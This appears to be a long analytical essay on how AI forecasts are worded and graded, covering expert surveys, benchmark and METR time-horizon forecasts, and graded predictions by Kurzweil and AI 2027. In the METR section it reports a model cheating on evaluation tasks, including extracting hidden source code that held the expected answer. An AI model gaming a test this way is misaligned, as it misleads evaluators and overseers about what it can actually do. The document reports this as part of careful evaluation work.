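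One author replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some respondents had objected that the slow scenario had already happened. The team had tested a version that described current capabilities, but adding material makes a survey longer, and people answer long surveys less carefully.

The report made the slow scenario sound more modest than it was. Murphy and colleagues summarised it as progress reaching a plateau "at close-to-current levels", but a household robot that could load a dishwasher would have been more than a small improvement in 2025. The programming part, though, soon looked less ambitious. In May 2026, METR, which tests AI on software tasks, found that one model could complete tasks of about three hours with 80 percent success, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Doing half of all eight-hour freelance jobs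 no longer seems far off, though freelance work is messier than a test.

These differences could make the 2030 vote hard to interpret. If AI's programming ability is at the "rapid" level but household robots are still at the "slow" one, some panel members may choose "moderate" as a compromise, while others choose "rapid" because they think software matters more. The instructions allowed for uneven progress and required a judgement "in sum", but included no weights for the different capabilities.

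### Asking for the belief and the vote separately

titotal suggested asking respondents for their own probability of each scenario, then for the chance that each would be the panel's most common choice. A further question could ask what share of the panel would agree with them if progress turned out, in their own judgement, to be rapid. The probability for each scenario would tell readers what experts believe, and the institute could score the predictions about the panel. To score the last one, it would also have to ask respondents in 2030 which scenario they thought had happened.

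A later survey by the institute's researchers used part of this approach. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, kept the three scenarios but asked for the probability that each would be the experts' most common choice. They told respondents to consider both how capable AI might be and how much experts might disagree about it. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It began before Bouchard published his criticism, so the criticism may not have prompted the new wording.

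The new question was clearer, but respondents still weren't asked for their own beliefs. The question also kept the instruction to select the scenario that "best represents your views". Respondents also saw the earlier panel's average vote shares, including about 22 percent for "rapid" in the preliminary results. Those figures could easily have influenced their answers, although a share of votes and a chance of winning are different quantities. Even an informed reader could misunderstand the question. In a blog post about the results, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) wrote that respondents predicted AI progress by "choosing among three scenarios".

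The panel's AGI question in spring 2026 likewise asked for a probability, not a share of votes. The Forecasting Research Institute has since used the three scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecast of the cybercrime losses the FBI will report for 2031, which is $46 billion if AI progress by 2030 is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's figure will be easy to look up, but a grader will also need to know which scenario happened. If the institute uses the panel's vote to decide and "moderate" wins, neither forecast will get a grade.

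## Forecasts tied to benchmarks and measurements

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for testing AI systems. A forecast that names a benchmark, a score and a date can still be open to interpretation, because the problems and the rules for marking them can change after someone makes the forecast. Two careful tests of the same model can also produce very different scores.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

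Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, whereas the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave this a 50 percent chance by 2042.

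| Measure | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55 percent, later 71.7 | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
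| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2 percent, later 24 | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4 percent | 2 percent | 0.625 percent |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The forecasters did worse on revenue and public concern, predicting about half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of concern. Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained the answer, which is reasonably good calibration, but for revenue only 58 percent did.

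Part of the revenue error came from the question's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even threefold growth from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure doesn't explain most of the error.

The benchmark results are less reliable than they look. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3 percent and later raised it to 72.6, which increased the median forecaster's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. OSWorld's developers had also replaced most of its tasks in July 2025, so by December the test was largely different from the one participants had forecast scores on. For FrontierMath, OpenAI measured the 24 percent starting score itself, while Epoch AI ran the tests for the final result. Epoch AI's best score for the same OpenAI model was 18.7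 percent.

Four other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for a type of dangerous capability. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that it would raise the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI did raise it, so the forecast's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.49. The organisers had to annul the question about persuasion because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

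People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about the scores and disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected AGI around 2031. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores show about progress towards human-level AI, and the scores alone can't resolve that disagreement.

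### Three time horizons for one model

METR's time horizon is an attempt to express scores in more meaningful units. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50 percent horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first estimates how long a human expert would take on each task in a collection, called a suite. It then has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time:

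chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50 percent horizon (the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half), and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent.

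A model's estimated time horizon depends on the suite of tasks used to measure it. When METR introduced a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from under three hours to 3 hours 34 minutes, though the model hadn't changed. A forecast that GPT-5's horizon would exceed three hours would therefore have been wrong on the old suite but right on the new one.

The estimates also depend on how METR treats cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its usual harness, the software that sets a model's tools, memory and number of attempts. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

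| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of these figures robust. The figure that counts cheating as failure seems the most defensible for a forecast about ability, since stealing an answer doesn't show that a model could have worked it out. It may still be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a high estimate.

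Long tasks were already the weakest part of the measurement. METR (2026) reported in its January update that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

Forecasters who extend the trend line also need to specify whose calculation counts, since two statisticians can get different horizons from the same test results. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted the systems' successes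 and failures better.

### 62.7 percent or 99.9 percent

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games show how much a harness can affect results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The lower score came from the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

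Suppose a forecaster had given a 15 percent chance that an AI system would score at least 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026. The forecast would resolve yes with the Provider Adapter, for a Brier score of 0.72, and no with the Standard harness, for a Brier score of 0.02. A question about Astra's score could be even more ambiguous, because the model has several settings for how much it reasons before acting. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 percent at the "low" setting to 62.7 percent at the highest. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning.

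OpenAI had argued for such a change before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. Sol therefore had to work out each game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products.

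That is a good reason to use the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8 percent on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

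ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes both kinds of result and describes each harness. Someone who wrote a forecast when the benchmark came out in March could not have named the Provider Adapter, but could have required "the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare all models at the time of this forecast". Without such a rule, each new harness can add another possible answer. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 percent, cleared every level in a harness that Nvidia built.

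### Benchmarks that someone corrected or abandoned

In June 2026, Epoch AI reissued its FrontierMath benchmark with corrections for errors in 42 percent of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. The survey participants' forecast for 2025 was 40 percent and the result was 40.7, but both figures were for the uncorrected problems. The same models might have scored quite differently on the new version.

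Anyone with an open forecast about FrontierMath must now decide which version it refers to. A strict reader would use the original, since the forecaster had seen that one, but testers have little reason to run new models on problems they know are faulty. By September, Epoch AI considered even the corrected top tier too easy to tell the best models apart. Astra had scored 97.6 percent on it, which OpenAI rounded to 98 in its launch announcement, so a forecast of "at least 98 percent" would be true only by the rounded figure.

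Faults in SWE-bench Verified may change how people should judge the 2025 survey's forecast of the top score. The median participant predicted 88 percent, and the best model reached 80.9 percent. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because it estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems had errors. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

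That comes to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A flawless programmer might then have scored only about 84 percent, so the forecasters may have judged the models correctly but overestimated the highest possible score. Some of the 82 must have been solvable, however, because Epoch AI had found that, between them, models had solved 87 percent of the benchmark's problems. The audit also found that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, which would have raised scores.

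OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, and it later withdrew its backing from SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming problems. A forecast that relies on companies' announcements can lose its data source when a leading company stops reporting a score, even though other people can still run the tests.

Published scores can change within hours, too. According to The Next Web, a Fortune journalist compared saved copies of OpenAI's page announcing Astra and found five altered figures. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. A grading rule that relies on OpenAI's launch page should therefore specify the day the grader will read it.

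### Did METR's best horizon exceed 16 hours?

Suppose someone had forecast in January 2026 that "METR's best 50 percent horizon exceeds 16 hours by the end of 2026". The forecast names a measure, a publisher, a threshold and a date.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR and came third in the 2025 survey, predicted on January 14 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She gave a 20 percent chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance that it would be above about 40 hours. These numbers imply a realistic probability, roughly 75 percent, that it would exceed 16 hours. By March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra thought her forecast had been much too conservative.

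On May 8, METR published an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The wording is confusing because the interval starts below the stated minimum. The two parts probably express different kinds of uncertainty. METR considers its suite unreliable above 16 hours, which is likely why it didn't give a more exact figure, and the interval seems to reflect how much the estimate could vary with so few long tasks.

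"At least 16 hours" includes exactly 16 hours, so it doesn't establish that the horizon exceeded 16 hours. A grader could reasonably mark the forecast true because the horizon was almost certainly not exactly 16 hours, or keep it open because METR hadn't published a higher number.

METR changed the measure in November, adding tasks far longer than those in the original suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. If that figure is METR's 50 percent estimate, it is around 40 hours and clearly above the threshold, provided the forecast allows a new suite.

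| How the grader reads the forecast | Deciding value | Grade | Brier score for 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bound of 16 hours is enough | "At least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview | True | 0.06 |
| Version 1.1 must give an exact estimate above 16 hours | None, if METR publishes no other by the deadline | False | 0.56 |
| The whole interval must be above 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview | False, unless a later interval qualifies | 0.56 |
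| Graders discard cheating attempts | 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol | True | 0.06 |
| A newer suite counts | About a work week for Astra | True, if this is the 50 percent estimate | 0.06 |

The following clauses would have settled the matter in advance:

1. The forecast is true if METR publishes a 50 percent time horizon of 16 hours or more for any AI model by December 31, 2026. Later revisions make no difference.
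2. The value may come from Time Horizon 1.1 or from any suite that METR adopts to replace it.
3. METR must have tested the model in its own standard harness, not one supplied by the model's developer.
4. Cheating attempts count as failures. If METR publishes several estimates, the grader uses the one that follows this rule, even if METR doubts its accuracy.
5. The grader uses the point estimate and ignores the interval. If METR gives only a lower bound, the grader treats the bound as the estimate.
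6. If METR stops publishing time horizons before any value qualifies, the grader annuls the question.

Under these clauses, the value for Mythos Preview would have made the forecast true in May, assuming METR tested the model in the usual way. GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours would not have been enough.

The second clause is open to dispute. Holding the forecast to version 1.1 would keep the meaning of an hour the same throughout the year, but it would put the threshold where that suite stops being reliable. Allowing a replacement seems better here, though a forecaster would have to consider that METR might make the new suite harder or easier. The first clause also has a drawback. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may take some time to measure a new model or may skip it, so a model released in December could be good enough and still not count.

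Using an 80 percent threshold would have avoided much of the trouble. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80 percent horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon was 3.1 hours, a length at which METR has many more tasks to base its estimate on. METR published that figure while people were still answering the survey, which made the starting value of 1.5 hours that respondents had seen out of date.

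### Precise answers to minor questions

People care whether METR's number is 15 hours or 17 mainly because of what they think it means. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often suggest or say outright that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. The chart shows how well models do on software tasks, so this is another case of readers taking a claim about capability as a claim about jobs.

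AI agents can do much worse on real work than their test results suggest. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), summarises OpenAI's figures on how its agents perform in the company's own research. The agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. Their 50 percent horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, would probably be below three hours for this work, while METR's newest results suggest about a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from figures like these that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, partly because test designers favour tasks that a computer can mark. He also says that progress on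 OpenAI's real tasks between June and October was much slower than METR's trend would predict.

METR's staff have started to test models on messier tasks. They asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

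But measures taken from real work also have problems. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may give models different tasks as the models improve, and this change in tasks can itself affect the success rate. The rate also varies greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, and at 29 percent of those that involved building environments for training and testing.

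Several imperfect measures can be informative together. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had three estimates, ranging from 11 hours to more than 270, and trusted none of them. But it used the model's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. An error in one benchmark suite is unlikely to affect all of these measures in the same way.

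Using several benchmarks has limits. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has units of equal size, so a one-point gain doesn't always mean the same amount of improvement. Averaging benchmarks doesn't fix this. Epoch AI also found that the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tended to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. Forecasts of the five are therefore not five separate tests of a forecaster.

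Forecasts are more useful when they combine measures that could diverge. Lifland and Erdil might expect the same score on next year's programming benchmark but could well disagree about what share of eight-hour research tasks OpenAI's agents will complete without help. Forecasts of that share would give better evidence of which of them is right, although OpenAI would control the count.

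## Long written predictions graded afterwards: Kurzweil's 2019 and AI 2027

Forecasts of a METR time horizon or a FrontierMath score include a number, but many influential predictions about AI are long passages of prose, and a grader has to decide which sentences are predictions before grading them. People have graded two such works in detail. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later decades. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company through to the end of 2027, when its systems are far more intelligent than people.

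### Kurzweil marks his own book

Kurzweil, an inventor, argues that information technology improves exponentially and therefore predictably. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counts 147 predictions for 2009 in the book. He marks 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counts the first two groups as successes, which gives him a success rate of 86 percent.

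His reasons for individual marks explain much of that figure.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's evidence | His mark |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers are commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery | People keep phones in their pockets and wear music players on their sleeves, and one jacket has 18 pockets for gadgets | Correct |
| Most portable computers have no keyboard | Cameras, music players and games consoles are portable computers too | Correct |
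| People typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies | Someone at a desk, with a phone, a headset and a printer, has close to a dozen, and a chip with several cores contains several computers | Essentially correct |

Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it was likely to come true within a year or two of the deadline. He argues that this is fair because he made his predictions by decade and his critics usually say he is wrong by decades or centuries.

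Kurzweil applies the same reasoning to his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029. If one first passes in 2033, Kurzweil accepts that Kapor will have won, but says his vision will still have been essentially correct. Someone planning for the rest of the century might agree, but the two men negotiated elaborate rules so that they wouldn't have to argue about whose vision was better. If Kurzweil had given a 90 percent chance and a computer first passed in 2033, his Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.81 with the agreed deadline and 0.01 with a 2033 deadline.

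### Volunteers mark it again

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has studied AI predictions, wanted an outside opinion on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or to say that they couldn't decide. Nine people volunteered, and one of them marked all 172. A second group marked the predictions separately through a website called Youtopia.

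Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, recruiting volunteers through *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*. He gave them 105 statements in random order and the same five answers to choose from. Thirty-four people took part, and 24 of them graded every statement. He told them to judge the statements against the world of 2019, although they were grading in 2020. This mattered because Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would be remote by 2019, which was false that year but briefly became true during the pandemic.

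| Who marked the predictions | Year predicted | Number of statements | Right, at least roughly | Wrong, at least roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94 percent | – |
| Kurzweil, second count | 2009 | 147 | 86 percent | 2 percent, plus 12 percent partly right |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42 percent | 46 percent |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30 percent | 57 percent |
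| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24 percent | 67 percent |

Kurzweil's first count comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, which calls scoring his predictions "difficult and contentious". The marks for 2019 were more emphatic than the table suggests. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 52 percent were plain "false" and 12 percent plain "true".

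Armstrong also measured how much the 2019 graders agreed. He numbered the five possible answers from 1 (true) to 5 (false) and calculated the standard deviation of the answers for each statement. It would be 0 if everyone gave the same answer, and 2 if half said "true" and half said "false". The average across statements was 0.97, about what an even split between "weakly true" and "weakly false" would produce.

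The graders agreed unanimously on five statements, all of which they marked false. Most of these described convincing virtual reality, such as phone calls with projected images so lifelike that a caller might seem to be in the room. The graders disagreed most about the claim that computing would be everywhere, so that a student without a computer would rarely have a problem. Armstrong thinks they may have interpreted "everywhere" and "rarely" differently.

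Whole groups of graders can also differ in strictness. Armstrong's volunteers and the Youtopia group graded the same predictions for 2009, and their results differed by 12 points.

### Where Kurzweil's extra 44 points come from

Kurzweil's 86 percent for 2009 is 44 points above the figure from Armstrong's nine volunteers. Much of this gap must come from statements that Kurzweil considers true and the volunteers consider false. The 12 late predictions that he graded "essentially correct" account for only 8 points, and counting every "cannot decide" in his favor would raise the volunteers' figure only to 54 percent.

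Different readings of ordinary words seem to explain much of this. One reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil appears to call something "common" if people can buy it, whatever its price and however few people have it. He defends a prediction that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" by pointing to their use in image sensors and some other specialised parts. He is grading whether the chips are in use at all, while most readers would take "commonly used" to mean that they are widely used.

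The score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil found 108 predictions and later 147 in the same book, while Armstrong found 172. In an example from one of Armstrong's graders, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The grader marked the first part false and the second true, for a score of one out of two. Someone who treated the passage as a single prediction would have given it no credit. Dividing can also lower a score, because four statements that depend on the same mistaken assumption count as four errors instead of one.

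Some of the volunteers may not have known what was on sale in 2009. A reader suggested showing graders Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many changed their marks. That would be a good test of this explanation, because learning that a product existed might change a grader's mark, but it won't if the grader doesn't think a jacket with 18 pockets counts as a computer.

Self-interest probably plays a part too. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist marked his own forecasts as 66 percent correct and 22 percent essentially correct. The total, 88 percent, is almost the same as Kurzweil's.

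Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He thought even 30 percent accuracy was much better than chance, since many of the predictions were quite specific, but he admitted that this was only an impression. Some of the predictions were easy. The 2019 graders gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue, though Armstrong points out that plenty of people in 1999 had more utopian expectations.

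### What to do with the ambiguous ones

Arb Research, a consultancy, later graded predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can see that far ahead. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he picked the three because they were famous for their stories, not for being right, and that Arb used only their non-fiction.

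Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction the three had published, and paid contractors to help grade the predictions it found. Most had no clear date, so Arb set the deadlines itself, generally by assuming that the author was looking as far ahead as he did, on average, in his dated predictions.

Karnofsky's percentages leave out predictions that Arb marked as ambiguous or near misses. The table compares his figures with the results of two other ways of treating those predictions.

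| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Score if ambiguous counts as wrong | Score if left out | Score if it counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 35 percent | 44 percent | 56 percent |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 40 percent | 47 percent | 54 percent |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 28 percent | 32 percent | 39 percent |

The same marks give Asimov scores up to 21 points apart, depending on the scoring rule. He scores higher than Clarke only under the most generous rule, and Heinlein comes last under all three.

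Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction, from what was already generally known to what no existing trend pointed to. Heinlein got only 1 of his 17 difficult predictions right, leaving out one ambiguous case, while Clarke got 14 of 24. A plain success rate would not have shown how much of Heinlein's modest score came from safe predictions, such as that there would be no time travel.

One dispute was over Heinlein's 1949 prediction, "Interplanetary travel is waiting at your front door", which he said was yours when you paid for it. Arb's grader took this to mean commercial trips for ordinary customers. A reader objected that Heinlein meant the technology would be available as soon as someone was willing to fund it, which would make the prediction much closer to true. They never agreed. The same reader did persuade Arb to change its mark on another Heinlein prediction, that a central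 electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, from right to ambiguous. Arb paid small rewards for corrections like this, which is a cheap way for a grader to find mistakes.

The programmer Dan Luu judged futurists much more harshly. He chose them from a Wikipedia list and gave Kurzweil 7 percent for accuracy, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent, and Patrick Dixon, the best of those he could score, 10 percent. Luu's 7 percent and Kurzweil's 86 percent can't be compared directly, because Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions rather than the 147 from the book.

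Luu's marks for Steve Yegge, a software engineer who made nine predictions in 2004, are better evidence of how much lenient grading can raise a score, because the predictions and the grader stay the same. Luu gave the predictions 4.5 out of 9, or 50 percent, when he took them as written. He estimated that they would earn between 7 and 8, or 78 to 89 percent, if he gave credit for being right about the general direction, as people often do with futurists.

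A success rate also can't show whether a forecaster was overconfident. Karnofsky cites a study that judged about 45 percent of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser thinks they presented the forecasts as 90 to 95 percent certain. If they meant 90 percent, their average Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50 percent every time. This result fits Karnofsky's view that past futurists were overconfident but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. However, the score depends on Muehlhauser's guess about how certain Kahn and Wiener meant to sound.

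In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer considers Brier scores inappropriate for predictions like these. He had a language model mark some of Asimov's predictions on Arb's simpler scale of 2 for right, 1 for ambiguous and 0 for wrong. The model gave the same mark as Arb on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found, and was generally stricter.

### Half marks for being nearly right

Some forecasters publish a rule for near misses in advance. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss. A partial is a prediction that was right about the direction but failed a specific condition, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or a different company was responsible.

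State of AI Report (2026) reports 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses for predictions made from 2018 to 2025. The overall score depends on how much credit a partial gets.

| Credit for a partial | All 69 predictions | The 10 made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 percent | 20 percent |
| Half | 57 percent | 45 percent |
| Full | 67 percent | 70 percent |

The 2025 predictions produced two hits, five partials and three misses. They are the worst set in the report's history if partials count as misses, and slightly better than the overall record if partials count as hits. Half credit is a reasonable compromise, but it gives the same score to a prediction that missed its threshold by 1 percent and one that named the wrong company.

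Like Brooks, the report's writers grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partial grades. But they publish a reason for each grade and leave the original wording unchanged, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the total.

They are also much stricter than Kurzweil about time. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Nobody had done so by the deadline, so they marked the prediction as a miss. They kept that grade even though someone later spent that much, whereas Kurzweil would presumably have called the prediction essentially correct.

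### How fast is reality moving through *AI 2027*?

In early 2026, Eli Lifland and his colleagues graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing its account of 2025 with what had happened. They tried to measure how late its predictions were rather than excuse or penalize lateness. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the results as a "pace of progress", where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

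The pace for one measure can be worked out in four steps:

1. Take today's real value.
2. Find the date at which that value appears in the scenario.
3. Count the time from the scenario's starting point to that date.
4. Divide it by the real time that has passed since the same starting point.

pace = scenario time covered / real time elapsed

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and $500 billion six months later, in October. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, after two months. The valuation therefore grew at 2/6, or about 0.33, of the scenario's pace.

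Lifland and his co-authors reached an overall figure of about 0.65, and the same formula reproduces the dates they inferred from it. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 and the middle of 2029, which matches their range of "late-2027 to mid-2029".

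The 65 percent is a measure of pace, while Kurzweil's 86 percent is the share of his predictions that came true. A scenario could have a pace of 0.65 even if every one of its predictions came true late, and the State of AI Report would then grade most of them as misses.

Some readers think most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If so, ten years of his timetable took twenty real years, a pace of 0.5, and his predictions for 2019 should come true around 2039. If his predictions are instead all ten years early, those for 2019 should come true in 2029. Armstrong has suggested grading them again on both dates. Neither calculation helps with predictions that technology would take a direction it didn't take. For example, Kurzweil expected computers to be using carbon nanotubes by 2019, but progress in silicon chips hasn't brought that measurably closer.

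### The measures behind the 65 percent

The measures in *AI 2027* moved at very different speeds.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Approximate pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | From 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent | 0.2, if the scenario's score rises steadily |
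| 80 percent time horizon | A curve from the authors' model | METR's measurements | 1.04 or 0.66, depending on the curve |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule, though the largest training run may not have grown | About 1 |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rises during 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the scenario began | Near 0 |

The time horizon has two values because the graph that Lifland and his co-authors originally published contained an error. AI was progressing at 0.66 of the predicted pace when measured against the curve on that graph, but slightly faster than predicted when measured against a typical curve from the model that was supposed to produce it. A strict grader would use the published graph, since that is what readers saw, but the model's curve is a better guide to whether the reasoning behind the forecast was sound.

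The SWE-bench result may make progress look slower than it was. OpenAI later found faulty problems in the benchmark. Because of them, even a flawless programmer might have scored only about 84 percent, so the scenario's forecast of 85 percent may have been nearly impossible to reach.

The most troublesome row is the last one, which covers "uplift", the factor by which AI multiplies the speed of AI research. Lifland and his co-authors say the score is low mainly because they now think uplift was smaller in early 2025 than they had believed, so their estimate for the end of the year is close to their original estimate for the beginning. AI may have become considerably more useful to researchers during 2025, but the formula would still give a pace near zero because the starting value was wrong.

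One such result can noticeably lower an average. If four categories had a pace of 0.8 and a fifth had a pace of 0, the mean would be 0.64.

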